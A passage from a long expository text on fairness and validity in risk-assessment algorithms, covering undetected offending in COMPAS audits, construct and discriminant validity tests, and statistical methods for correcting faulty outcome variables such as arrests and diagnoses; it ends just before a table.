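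Two of the assumptions can't be checked with the available data. One is how much of each group's offending is committed by people who already have an arrest record, and the other is how closely undetected offences follow past arrests. Zilka and colleagues tried a range of values for both, and the Black–White gaps changed little. The results for Hispanic people changed a lot, probably because the victim survey included too few of them to estimate their arrest rates.

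A bigger weakness is that the study applied national arrest rates to a single county, even though arrest rates differ considerably between places such as Memphis and Nashville. The FBI data from 16 states also showed lower arrest rates for Black than for White offenders in violent crimes known to police, which makes the result for the PSA's violence score harder to interpret. The study also matched people on their past offences rather than estimating who would reoffend after receiving a score, so it can't provide a corrected false positive rate or PPV.

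### How much hidden offending would change the verdict

A researcher can calculate how many missing offences it would take to overturn a finding, without estimating how many there are. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied it to ProPublica's data in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They assumed that there were no false arrests and, to simplify the mathematics, that police caught every Black reoffender but missed some White ones. They defined α as the share of all White defendants who reoffended without being arrested.

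At α = 12%, or about 294 hidden White reoffenders in ProPublica's table, White and Black defendants would have reoffended at the same rate. It is not known how many of the 294 were flagged, so the method gives a range for each White error rate. The false positive rate would be between 5% and 29% for White defendants and 45% for Black defendants. The false negative rate would be between 37% and 60% for White defendants and 28% for Black defendants. Under these assumptions, the gaps in error rates would remain even with equal base rates, although many people had read Chouldechova's formula as meaning that they would vanish.

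The gaps in error rates between Black and White defendants might be wider than they appear in the arrest data. Accounting for White reoffenders who were never arrested would narrow the gap in false positive rates only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23% of them, and the gap in false negative rates only if it had flagged more than 52%. Both can't be true, so at least one gap must be wider than it looks. If police had missed White reoffenders at random, the White false positive rate would be 16% and the White positive predictive value (PPV) 77%. COMPAS would look biased against Black defendants on Northpointe's measure as well as ProPublica's.

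Calibration is easier to overturn. Fogliato and colleagues found that a standard statistical test would reject equal calibration if there were 20 hidden White reoffenders, all with a score of 8. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, rejecting it would take 30.

The method can also show that a tool that looks biased may not be. On data from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, a score the researchers had built appeared to overestimate risk for White offenders. The apparent bias would disappear if police had missed 7% of White reoffenders and no Black ones. Lowering White offenders' scores to correct it could therefore widen racial disparities for no good reason.

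These results show what is possible under the assumptions, but the extreme cases are unlikely. The White false positive rate, for example, reaches its lowest possible value only if every hidden reoffender was flagged. The assumption that police miss more White than Black offenders is plausible for drug crime but doubtful for violence. For violent offences, an analyst would have reason to rerun the calculation with the extra hidden offending among Black defendants instead.

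Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated this kind of analysis. The user draws a causal diagram of how the records go wrong and sets a limit on the share of wrong outcomes. A program then searches for the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure that fit both the data and the diagram. For COMPAS, it reproduced the earlier ranges exactly.

The analysis covered 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research and looked for three problems: errors in the proxy, people missing from the data, and other decisions by the same organization that change the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank charges. About 60% of the datasets had all three. In one dataset, if 5% of outcomes were wrong and 5% of people were missing, the gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible, so the original test showed almost nothing.

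Predictive parity was the most fragile of the measures they tested. Demographic parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group, was the most robust because it doesn't use the outcome. In the two-group example, the tool flags 45% of each group however many offenders police catch. But a tool that flagged people by lottery would also satisfy demographic parity, and Chouldechova thinks the measure is hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

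The false negative rate was 25% in every column of the example. Fawkes and colleagues confirm that arrest data give the correct rate if there are no false arrests and the chance of detection doesn't depend on a person's features. Real policing probably breaks the second condition. Suppose police watch people with long records more closely, and long records also raise scores. If police catch 60% of the flagged reoffenders in group A and 20% of the unflagged ones, they still catch half overall. But the records then contain 180 flagged and 20 unflagged reoffenders, which gives a false negative rate of 10% instead of 25%. Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible, so that they can see which added assumptions produce a reassuring answer.

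### COMPAS as a standard test

After 2016, computer scientists adopted ProPublica's file as a standard dataset for testing new methods of making algorithms fairer. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn against this in *It's COMPASlicated*. Some researchers treat the arrests as correct and then add artificial errors to test whether their method still works, although the data already contain an unknown number of real errors.

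Using arrest as the outcome is only one of the problems with the data. Judges used the scores to make decisions about release before trial, but the two-year outcome includes arrests after a case had closed. The length of the follow-up also depended on whether a defendant had a new arrest. The file treats Hispanic as a race, and officers can record race inconsistently. ProPublica had to match scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases.

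The features also reflect differences in policing. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests suggested real trouble if the man was White but meant little if he was Black, because police there constantly arrested Black men for trivial things.

Researchers can still use the file to show that a method can equalize error rates for rearrest in Broward County, but not that the method would make courts fairer. Even with a fair score, decisions depend on local rules and a judge's discretion, and some studies suggest that judges depart from the recommendations more often for Black defendants than for White ones.

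### Disputes about measurement and disputes about values

Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is itself an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold several conflicting ideas of what it is. In their view, ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things. Predictive parity reflects the idea that a score should mean the same for everyone, while equal error rates reflect the idea that no group should suffer more mistakes than another. Choosing between them is a choice of values, and Jacobs and Wallach object to presenting it as mathematics because that makes it harder for the people most affected to take part in the choice.

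This explanation fails in the two-group example. Supporters of either idea would approve of the tool if they could see who reoffended, and would condemn it based on the arrest records. They have no disagreement about values to resolve, but they need to know the detection rate in each group.

A real conflict of values appears once the true base rates differ. If 500 people reoffended in one group and 300 in the other, an imperfect tool with the same PPV in both groups could not also have the same error rates, even with perfect records. COMPAS may involve both kinds of dispute. Jacobs and Wallach blame its use of arrests for the disparities that ProPublica found. The sensitivity analysis suggests that the link is less direct, because undetected offending can hide a disparity as well as create one. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects a difference in offending, so we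 can't tell how much of the conflict between the two measures better records would remove.

Better records would also leave a broader disagreement unresolved. Jacobs and Wallach point out that parity measures cover a single system and leave out the society around it. In the example, 400 people reoffend in each group, but police arrest 300 of them in group B and only 200 in group A. Some would call that unfair no matter how evenly the tool flags people, while others would say the complaint is about the police, not the tool.

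## Testing whether a score measures what it should

Developers and agencies often describe a risk tool as "validated". The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) uses the word in its usual sense, for measuring how strongly the tool's risk categories are related to the outcomes in the county's records. A study like this can show that police arrest people in the higher categories more often, but not that those people commit more crimes, because nobody recorded how many crimes each person committed. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety, and in the 1950s they worked out what other evidence could help.

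### When a correlation is not enough

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained an idea from an American Psychological Association committee they both sat on. The committee had to specify what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. If a tester cares only about one measurable result, it is enough to show that the test correlates with that result. Construct validity matters when no available result fully captures the quality the tester wants to measure.

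"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose the test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt his thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain this pattern, but ambition would not.

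Arrest is an observable sign of reoffending, as sweating palms are of anxiety. Northpointe (2011) writes in its guide for COMPAS users that construct validity is "relevant only for the COMPAS needs scales", which cover problems such as drug use and unstable housing. For the risk scales, it reports AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 for arrests, returns to prison and other official outcomes. These results would be enough if courts used the scales only to forecast official records. But a judge who reads "risk of recidivism" as the risk of a new crime is treating the score as a measure of something that nobody observed. Under Cronbach and Meehl's rule, that interpretation needs its own evidence.

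A measure can be better than the standard first used to judge it. People originally trusted mercury thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, because different observers got the same reading and samples of the same material melted at almost the same point. A score trained on arrests could likewise track offending better than arrests do, and it would if the errors in arrest records were purely random. But the case for thermometers eventually relied on melting points and gas pressures rather than touch, and a comparable case for a risk score would need evidence from outside the arrest records.

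*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats independence between methods of measurement as central to validating a test. Every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, so two tests may agree because they share the trait or because they share the method. To find out which, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations.

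In one example, which uses data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at between 0.63 and 0.78. But their ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with honesty scores on the word test, and the highest such correlation for any trait was 0.16. The ratings apparently reflected a general impression of each child much more than four separate qualities.

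Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. They also require discriminant evidence that a test does not correlate too strongly with measures of other things. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

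### Eight kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach combine these traditions in a list for people who build or audit algorithms. Several of their examples are about value-added models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. The table adds results from Northpointe's guide and from Campbell and Fiske.

| Kind of evidence | Question | Result from a real tool |
|---|---|---|
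| Test-retest reliability | Does a person who hasn't changed get the same score again? | A value-added model gave a New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | COMPAS scores probably do, since the tool draws on theories of crime |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The Allegheny tool predicts foster placement, which misses undiscovered abuse |
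| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher got a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does it partly measure something else? | Subtests of a 1930s social intelligence test correlated with one another no better than with tests of mental alertness |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not built into it? | Black and White patients with the same Impact Pro score differed in health |
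| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores fit what researchers believe about the construct? | People with higher scores on COMPAS's criminal associates scale tended to have a first arrest at a younger age (a correlation of −0.28) |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the scores? | One value-added system gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-White and poorer pupils, and districts have used such scores in deciding whom to keep |

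Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a tool doesn't pass or fail the list as a whole. The items also differ in how much they prove. Face validity mostly catches absurdities. A fixed formula easily achieves reliability because it always gives the same file the same score, but a small change in how officials collect the data can still expose a fault. Universal Credit's developers could have found the error in their income calculation by moving the start of the one-month window and checking whether a claimant's measured income changed.

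"Predictive validity" is the most confusing name on the list. Northpointe uses it to mean that the risk scales predict arrests and similar records. Jacobs and Wallach reserve it for predicting facts that the developer did not build into the measure, so predicting arrests does not qualify as predictive validity for a tool whose target is arrest.

Ignoring content validity can make unlike results look comparable. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model that predicts child abuse and neglect from insurance claims, with an AUC of 0.62. The Allegheny tool has an AUC of 0.78, but for predicting placement in foster care. The paper compares the two figures and treats the difference as a sign that richer data improves prediction. Richer data may well help, but an agency's placement decisions may also be easier to predict than abuse, especially from that agency's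 own records.

### When two tools share a mistake

Convergent evidence is persuasive only if the measures could have disagreed. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably correlate with other tools that use arrest as a proxy for crime, and that this agreement would hide the problem with that proxy.

Suppose that two scores each combine a person's offending, his exposure to the police and some noise of their own, with all of these unrelated and on a standard scale. If both scores give offending a weight of 0.2 and exposure a weight of 0.8, the correlation between them is

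0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68

although each score correlates at only 0.2 with offending. If the weights are the other way round, the two scores still correlate at 0.68, but each now correlates at 0.8 with offending. An auditor who knows only that the tools agree can't tell a pair of good measures of offending from a pair of good measures of policing. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, two tools trained on arrests share a method, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

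The convergent evidence for the needs scales in Northpointe's guide has a milder version of this problem. It comes from a 2010 study in the California Department of Corrections, in which Farabee and colleagues compared nine COMPAS scales with matching scales from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), an older assessment that Northpointe called a "gold standard" because it led the market. The guide describes the results as very strong evidence of construct validity. The highest correlation, 0.64, was between the two criminal history scales, which both count past dealings with the law. The scales for housing, drug use, work, money and criminal companions correlated at between 0.48 and 0.57. The correlations for criminal attitudes (0.20), family (0.16) and leisure (0.05) were not statistically significant. Agreement was thus weak on attitudes, the construct that most needed supporting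 evidence because it is the hardest of these to observe directly.

The correlations with age at first arrest are better evidence in one respect because, as Northpointe points out, the age came from official records and the needs scales from interviews and self-reports. Campbell and Fiske would want the methods to differ in this way. But age at first arrest also depends on how heavily police patrol a boy's neighbourhood, and the same neighbourhood may affect his answers about friends, school and money.

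### What a second source adds

A second source is useful when it goes wrong for different reasons from the first. Blood tests helped to expose the fault in the health-cost score because a patient's kidney function does not depend on what his insurer paid. For violence, researchers can ask the people involved. *Violence by people discharged from acute psychiatric inpatient facilities and by others* describes a study that followed 1,136 patients for a year after they left hospital. Every ten weeks, the researchers asked the patients about violence towards others, and they supplemented the answers with informants' reports and with police and hospital records. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data*, which describes the same project, the researchers calculated rates of violence from all three sources. An informant may report an assault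 that the patient hides, and police records may include one that neither of them mentions.

With three sources whose errors are unrelated, a researcher can estimate how well each one tracks the construct without ever observing it. Let a, b and c be the correlations of self-reports, informants' reports and police records with actual violence. If the sources agree only because all of them reflect violence, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with violence, such as ab for self-reports and informants. Dividing out the unknowns gives

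a² = (ab × ac) / bc

Suppose, with invented figures, that self-reports of violence correlate at 0.42 with informants' reports and 0.28 with police records, and that informants' reports correlate at 0.24 with police records. If the three measures share no errors, the correlation between self-reports and actual violence is √(0.42 × 0.28 / 0.24) = 0.7. The same method gives 0.6 for informants' reports and 0.4 for police records. If a risk score correlates at 0.35 with self-reports and shares none of their errors, its correlation with actual violence is 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5.

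The weak point is the assumption that errors in the different measures are independent. A patient and his mother may hide the same fight, which would make both their reports look more accurate than they are. The risk score may also share errors with the self-reports if its features come from interviews with the same person. An analyst can still investigate whether families conceal violence, but cannot learn what is missing from an arrest file by studying that file alone.

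Victim surveys rely on neither the police nor offenders' honesty, but they don't name offenders. They can therefore help check a tool's results for whole groups but not its ranking of individuals.

In their review of automated decisions in social systems, Liu and colleagues distinguish constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that someone could measure with enough resources, such as detailed health needs. For the second kind, an agency may only need to collect better data. They also warn that collecting it can have downsides. A county that visited random families to look for undiscovered abuse would learn how good its scores were, but it would be investigating parents nobody had complained about.

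When no better measure exists, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds for several proxies, such as rearrest and missed court hearings, and under different assumptions about the missing outcomes. The first check's usefulness depends on the choice of proxies. Rearrest and reconviction will often agree because a conviction usually begins with an arrest. Rearrest and missed hearings have more separate causes, but a missed hearing is hardly a measure of crime, so a score could predict missed hearings poorly and still predict reoffending well.

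The review's broader criticism is that evaluators test only whether scores predict outcomes, even though agencies use the scores to change those outcomes. This concern is close to consequential validity. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, and an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system that found weak effects or none. Graduation is easy to record, so researchers can test a programme this way without settling what "at risk" means. But such studies test the score and the help together, so a programme with a useless score could still produce a good result if its advising were excellent.

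### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Discriminant validity has an advantage over most of the list because the data often include what a score should not measure, even when they don't include the construct. An analyst who uses correlations alone has to decide how strong is too strong. Cronbach and Meehl thought that an intelligence-test item correlating at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would "surely be suspect", but they gave no general limit.

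In January 2026, Amanda Coston, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a formal test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The analyst chooses at least one permissible proxy, which is a reasonable if imperfect stand-in for the construct, and an impermissible one, such as race. To pass, the score must predict the permissible proxy better than the impermissible one. A score that has some correlation with race can still pass, since unequal schooling or poverty can link race to the construct itself.

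The first step is to calibrate the score separately to each outcome, using a set of people kept apart for this purpose. A COMPAS score of 8 is not a probability of anything, so the analyst fits a curve that converts each score s into the probability of an outcome:

P(outcome | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B))

The numbers A and B vary by outcome. For example, a score of 8 might correspond to a 60% chance of rearrest and a 30% chance of being under 25.

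The next step is to calculate how poorly the score predicted each outcome for each person in a new sample. The main measure is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual result. A 22-year-old man with a score of 8 and a new arrest has a loss of −ln(0.6) = 0.51 for rearrest and −ln(0.3) = 1.20 for youth, so the score predicted his rearrest better than his youth.

The analyst then subtracts one loss from the other for every person and applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. If there are several permissible proxies, she instead ranks the losses within each person and checks whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse than chance would explain. She needs a stricter threshold if she tests several models or impermissible outcomes, because each extra test is another chance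 to pass by luck.

Coston treats a pass as evidence that the score predicts the permitted outcome better than the forbidden one, following Karl Popper's view that a claim gains support by surviving an attempt to refute it. She treats a failure as inconclusive because the sample may be too small. If the score still fails with more data, she advises developers to reconsider what they are trying to predict and warns them against adjusting the model until it passes.

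### Law students and defendants

Coston first tried the method on records of American law-school applicants. She trained a simple model to predict from admission-test scores and undergraduate grades whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. She then used adversarial training to try to remove information about race from a second model and about gender from a third. Her COMPAS study used the existing scores from Broward County.

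| Score | Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Law-school model | First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Law-school model | Overall law-school grades | 0.65 |
| Law-school model | Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Law-school model | Race (White or not) | 0.89 |
| Law-school model | Gender | 0.50 |
| COMPAS | Rearrest within two years | 0.70 |
| COMPAS | Age under 25 | 0.69 |
| COMPAS | Race (Black or not) | 0.68 |

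In the law-school data, a randomly chosen White applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen non-White applicant 89% of the time (an AUC of 0.89), even though the model did not use race as an input. The test established discriminant validity for gender but not for race. A version of the model adjusted to remove information about race also failed the test for race, although its AUC had fallen to 0.64.

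For COMPAS, the test did not establish discriminant validity for age or race. The result for age was far from the threshold, but the p-value for race was 0.0255, just above the stricter threshold of 0.025 used for two tests. An appendix to the paper classifies the race comparison as a pass, apparently because it treats the comparison as a single test with the ordinary threshold of 0.05. Whether race passes or fails deserves little weight, because the p-value is so close to the stricter threshold.

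Coston concludes that the findings cast doubt on whether COMPAS scores do more than identify young defendants, but adds that an inconclusive result can't settle the question. She also notes that the COMPAS data leave out people courts detained, and that students' grades may depend on their school.

### The effect of unequal base rates

Some outcomes are easy to predict without knowing anything about the person. In the law-school data, 93% of the applicants were White. A score with no information at all, once calibrated, would give every applicant a 93% chance of being White, and its average log loss would be

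−(0.93 ln 0.93 + 0.07 ln 0.07) = 0.25

The same useless score would have a loss of 0.69 for first-year grades, because half the students are above the median. So it would appear to predict race far better than grades, although it predicts neither.

Calibrating the score separately to each outcome removes one distortion from base rates but leaves another, although Coston argues that it removes such distortions. Without calibration, a model built for an outcome with a 50% base rate gives probabilities that are much too low for one with a 93% base rate, and this can hide what the score reveals about race. Calibration fixes that, but an outcome with a base rate far from 50% is still less uncertain than one near 50%. The losses of 0.25 and 0.69 above differ even with perfect calibration.

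The paper's appendices report gaps in loss that show the size of the problem. In the table, a positive gap means the score had a lower loss on the impermissible outcome. The last column gives the gap an uninformative score would produce.

| Score and impermissible outcome | Base rate | Reported gap | Gap with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race | 93% | +0.50 | +0.44 |
| Law school, gender | about 56% | −0.03 | +0.01 |
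| COMPAS, age under 25 | about 21% | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| COMPAS, race | about 51% | −0.03 | 0.00 |

(The paper does not state the last three base rates, but its other figures imply them, given that about 45% of the COMPAS defendants had a new arrest.)

Base rates can explain the whole failure on age. A useless score would have done 0.17 better on youth than on rearrest, and COMPAS did only 0.14 better, so its scores contain somewhat more information about rearrest than about youth. The failure is therefore not evidence that COMPAS mainly identifies young people. For race in the law-school data, most of the gap also comes from the base rate, but the gap is about 0.06 larger than the base rate alone would produce. The AUC of 0.89 independently shows that the model separates applicants by race much better than by grades. The test works as intended only in the two comparisons with similar base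 rates, which are gender and race in COMPAS.

The version of the test that ranks several outcomes is affected even more. Coston reports that race was the best-predicted of four outcomes for 91% of applicants and the worst-predicted for 5%. If the score contained no information, race would still rank first for all the White applicants (93% of the total) and last for everyone else. This assumes that fewer than 93% of applicants passed the bar exam, which the paper's figures suggest. The same effect may also be why the model with race removed still failed.

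None of the appendices corrects for this. One replaces log loss with squared error, which gives a gap of 0.19 for race, but a useless score would give 0.18. Another treats overall grades as impermissible and finds that the model fails the test, as it should, but this check can't reveal the problem because both kinds of grades have similar base rates. The clearest sign of the problem is in a supplementary test on family income, which used membership in the top income group, about 8% of applicants, as the impermissible outcome. The model could barely predict membership in that group, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.65 for overall grades. Yet its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, which is the share of applicants outside the top group.

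The same flaw could let a bad tool pass the test. Suppose the permissible outcome is rearrest for a violent offence, with a base rate of 7%, and the impermissible one is race, in a sample that is half Black. Randomly assigned scores would have a loss of 0.25 for violent rearrest and 0.69 for race, so they would pass.

An analyst could reduce the problem by subtracting a useless score's loss from each loss, or by testing the difference between AUCs, which do not depend on the base rate. But subtraction tends to favour evenly split outcomes, because a score has less uncertainty to remove when most people have the same outcome. The AUCs for COMPAS are also so close, at 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, that a corrected test might be inconclusive. They do show that the scores sort people by age and race almost as well as by future arrest.

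That closeness may not be a defect. Police and courts record age almost perfectly, but arrest depends partly on luck, so even a flawless measure of offending would predict arrest imperfectly. If young people offend more, such a measure might predict youth about as well as it predicts arrest. Coston's method assumes that the permissible proxy reflects the construct better than the impermissible one does, which is hard to verify for arrest. A more direct way to check whether COMPAS adds anything to a defendant's age is to test how well it predicts rearrest among people of the same age.

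Coston acknowledges that a score could pass her test while predicting a poor proxy. A model that predicted arrest much better than it predicted race or age might still be measuring exposure to the police. An auditor with location data could test for this by using residence in a heavily policed district as the impermissible outcome, provided its base rate was close to that of rearrest.

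## Correcting for a faulty outcome variable

When a score tracks the wrong thing, a developer can abandon it or try to correct the outcome variable behind it, but the recorded outcomes alone can't show how large the correction should be. Suppose police arrest 20% of a group during the follow-up period and never arrest anyone by mistake. If they catch half of all reoffenders, 40% of the group reoffended. If they catch 80%, only 25% did. The arrest records are equally consistent with both rates, however many people they cover. Because of this identification problem, the developer needs information from outside the records, such as a detection rate from a victim survey.

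A developer who knows the detection rate (d) and the rate of false records (f) can apply the earlier formula for true risk to a whole group. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* confirms that it removes the bias exactly, but for rare events the result depends heavily on f. With a recorded rate of 3% and a detection rate of 50%, an f of 2% gives a true rate of 2.1%, while an f of 2.5% gives 1.1%. Estimating f to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 checked cases in which the event did not happen. Cases that are easy to check may also have different error rates from the rest.

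An agency can check a sample of cases when it can find out the truth, for example with a laboratory test for diabetes. *Who Is the Regression About?* recommends this check for labels that a language model assigned. People label a small sample by hand, without seeing the outcome under study, and the researcher uses their labels to estimate the bias and subtract it from the estimate for the full dataset. Developers of criminal justice tools have no such check and must get outside information less directly.

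### Choosing a better recorded outcome

The least demanding remedy is to train the same kind of model on a different outcome, which requires only a dataset with more than one candidate. In the hospital study, replacing cost with the number of chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores. The developer has to assume that the new outcome is closer to the construct for every group, which the recorded outcomes alone can't confirm.

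Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021) object in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* that removing a racial gap in one proxy does not guarantee that it disappears from the others. For example, a score that treats Black and White patients alike on the number of diagnosed conditions might still select Black patients only at higher blood pressures than White patients.

Often several outcomes are defensible, and a developer can combine them. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which ranks homeless people for housing services, adds up three predictions for the next 12 months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, call this kind of score an index model:

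S = w₁Ŷ₁ + w₂Ŷ₂ + w₃Ŷ₃

Each Ŷ is a prediction of one outcome, converted to a common scale. The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. Choosing a single outcome means giving it a weight of 1. A developer could instead combine the outcomes first and train one model on the result. This gives the same ranking if the model is an ordinary linear regression.

Suppose two patients compete for one place. On the common scale, Anna scores 2.0 for predicted cost and 1.0 for predicted illness, and Ben scores 1.0 and 1.8. Weights of 40% and 50% on cost both sound reasonable, but Ben wins by 1.48 to 1.40 at 40%, and Anna wins by 1.50 to 1.40 at 50%.

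### Is the freedom to choose a remedy?

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured how much the weights matter using the artificial health records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained models for the same three outcomes as the original study and, as in that study, the choice of outcome changed the racial make-up of the top 3% of patients much more than it changed the costs and illness that group accounted for. They then found that the weights that put the most Black patients in the group were 5% on total cost, 0% on avoidable cost and 95% on chronic conditions, which is nearly the same as using the chronic-conditions model alone.

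They also compared this freedom with a more familiar kind. For any one outcome, many models predict almost equally well but rank people slightly differently. Switching among these could change the selection of slightly over 2% of people when the target was total cost, and just over 1% when it was chronic conditions. Changing the weights on the three outcomes could change it for nearly 5%. (The formulas behind these figures suggest that the first two are shares of the people selected and the last a share of everyone in the sample. If so, the real difference is much larger.)

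This can be called a remedy because the hospital was already using a set of weights, with all the weight on cost. If several outcomes each have some merit, changing the weights can make the selection fairer without making it noticeably less useful. But the same search can also find the weights that select the fewest Black patients. In one simulation, one outcome favoured young patients and another favoured old ones, but a suitable mixture favoured the middle-aged, among whom the researchers had placed most of a protected group. A developer with enough candidate outcomes could therefore choose weights that produce a preferred list of people and justify those weights afterwards.

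The hospital has to decide what the programme is for, preferably before anyone sees which patients each set of weights would select. Weights chosen to fit that purpose are a remedy for the faulty outcome variable. If the hospital instead chooses weights for their results, it needs to justify them separately, because a patient who loses a place because of them can fairly ask why they were not slightly different.

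When the programme had room for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected kept their places under every possible weighting. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call such cases stable points, and suggest that a low share of them should make an agency think harder about which model to use, or whether to use one at all. An agency could also accept the stable cases automatically and have its staff focus on the rest. But stability shows only that the available outcomes agree. If all three understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, the programme will leave those people out under every weighting.

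### Inferring the construct from several proxies

Boeschoten and colleagues let the data determine how much each proxy counts. They treat health as a latent variable that causes all the proxies, and fit two sets of equations together. With R for race and k for the number of the proxy, they are, in simplified form:

Y* = bX + cR + noise

Yₖ = aₖ + λₖY* + eₖ

The first equation predicts health from the previous year's records. The second describes how each proxy responds to health, where λₖ is the strength of the response and eₖ is everything else that affects the proxy. The eight proxies are total cost, avoidable cost, the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure, cholesterol, and measures of diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

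The model can estimate health without observing it because it assumes that the proxies are related only through health:

p(Y₁, Y₂ | Y*) = p(Y₁ | Y*) p(Y₂ | Y*)

Among equally ill patients, the size of a patient's bill is unrelated to their cholesterol. The correlations between the proxies then show how closely each one follows what they have in common, much as the correlations between self-reports, informant reports and police records did for violence.

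The procedure needs the features, race and several proxies for each patient. Boeschoten and colleagues split the artificial hospital records in half and fitted the equations to one half. In the other half they set every patient's race to Black before predicting health, so that two patients who differed only in race got the same score. They compared the result with an imitation of the commercial cost score, and with a version of that score in which they handled race the same way. The table shows how many fewer chronic conditions White patients had than Black patients with the same score.

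| Score | Gap in chronic conditions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the cost score | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| Cost score, corrected for race | 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Latent health score | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Correcting the cost score for race removed less than half of the gap, while the latent score removed nearly all of it. Some of the latent score's success was to be expected because the number of chronic conditions is one of the eight proxies that define latent health.

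The model can also estimate how much a proxy differs by race among equally healthy patients if a term δₖR is added to the proxy's equation. For the logarithm of cost, δ was 0.198, so White patients cost 21.9% more than Black patients in the same estimated health (e^0.198 = 1.219). For chronic conditions, δ was larger, at 0.453. The paper's text and the caption of its table contradict each other about which group has higher values when δ is positive. If the text is right, White patients also had more recorded conditions at the same estimated health, as one would expect if doctors missed more of Black patients' illnesses.

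An analyst can't confirm from the data that the common cause of the proxies is health. With eight proxies, the analyst can test whether a single common cause fits their correlations. It may not, because avoidable cost is part of total cost. But no such test can detect an error that all the proxies share. If they all understated Black patients' illness to the same degree, Black patients would appear healthier in the model than they are.

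The same difficulty affects related methods. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses three or more imperfect labels for each case to correct an analysis, and these can come from different language models. Such labels are cheap to collect, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* requires proxies that are unaffected by whatever causes the recording error. For arrests, that would mean finding signs of crime that do not depend on policing.

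### Modelling how events are recorded

If only one proxy is available, a developer can describe how the true outcome comes to be recorded. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard do this for diabetes, which doctors often fail to diagnose. According to research they cite, 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with diabetes. A model trained on diagnoses will therefore underestimate everyone's risk, especially that of uninsured people.

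Their model has layers, which is why they call it hierarchical. A person's features predict the severity of the disease, u, on a continuous scale. The person has diabetes if u is at least 0, but gets a diagnosis only if

u − t − e ≥ 0

The threshold t is the extra severity needed for a diagnosis, and it is higher for uninsured people. The small random term e allows for differences between individuals, such as how readily they see a doctor. The model assumes that nobody has a mistaken diagnosis.

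Diagnoses alone aren't enough to determine t, so Mikhaeil and colleagues calculated it from the outside research. About 14% of adults have diabetes. On the model's scale, a threshold of 0.21 reduces the share with a diagnosis to about 11.8%, which leaves roughly one in six people with diabetes undiagnosed, the same proportion as among insured people. A threshold of 0.38 reduces the share to about 10.1%, which matches the level of underdiagnosis among uninsured people. They then fitted the rest of the model by Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and update it using the data. The output is each person's probability of having diabetes, diagnosed or not.

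They tested the model on a national health survey that had also measured blood sugar, so they knew who really had the disease. The log score in the table measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are, and values nearer zero are better.

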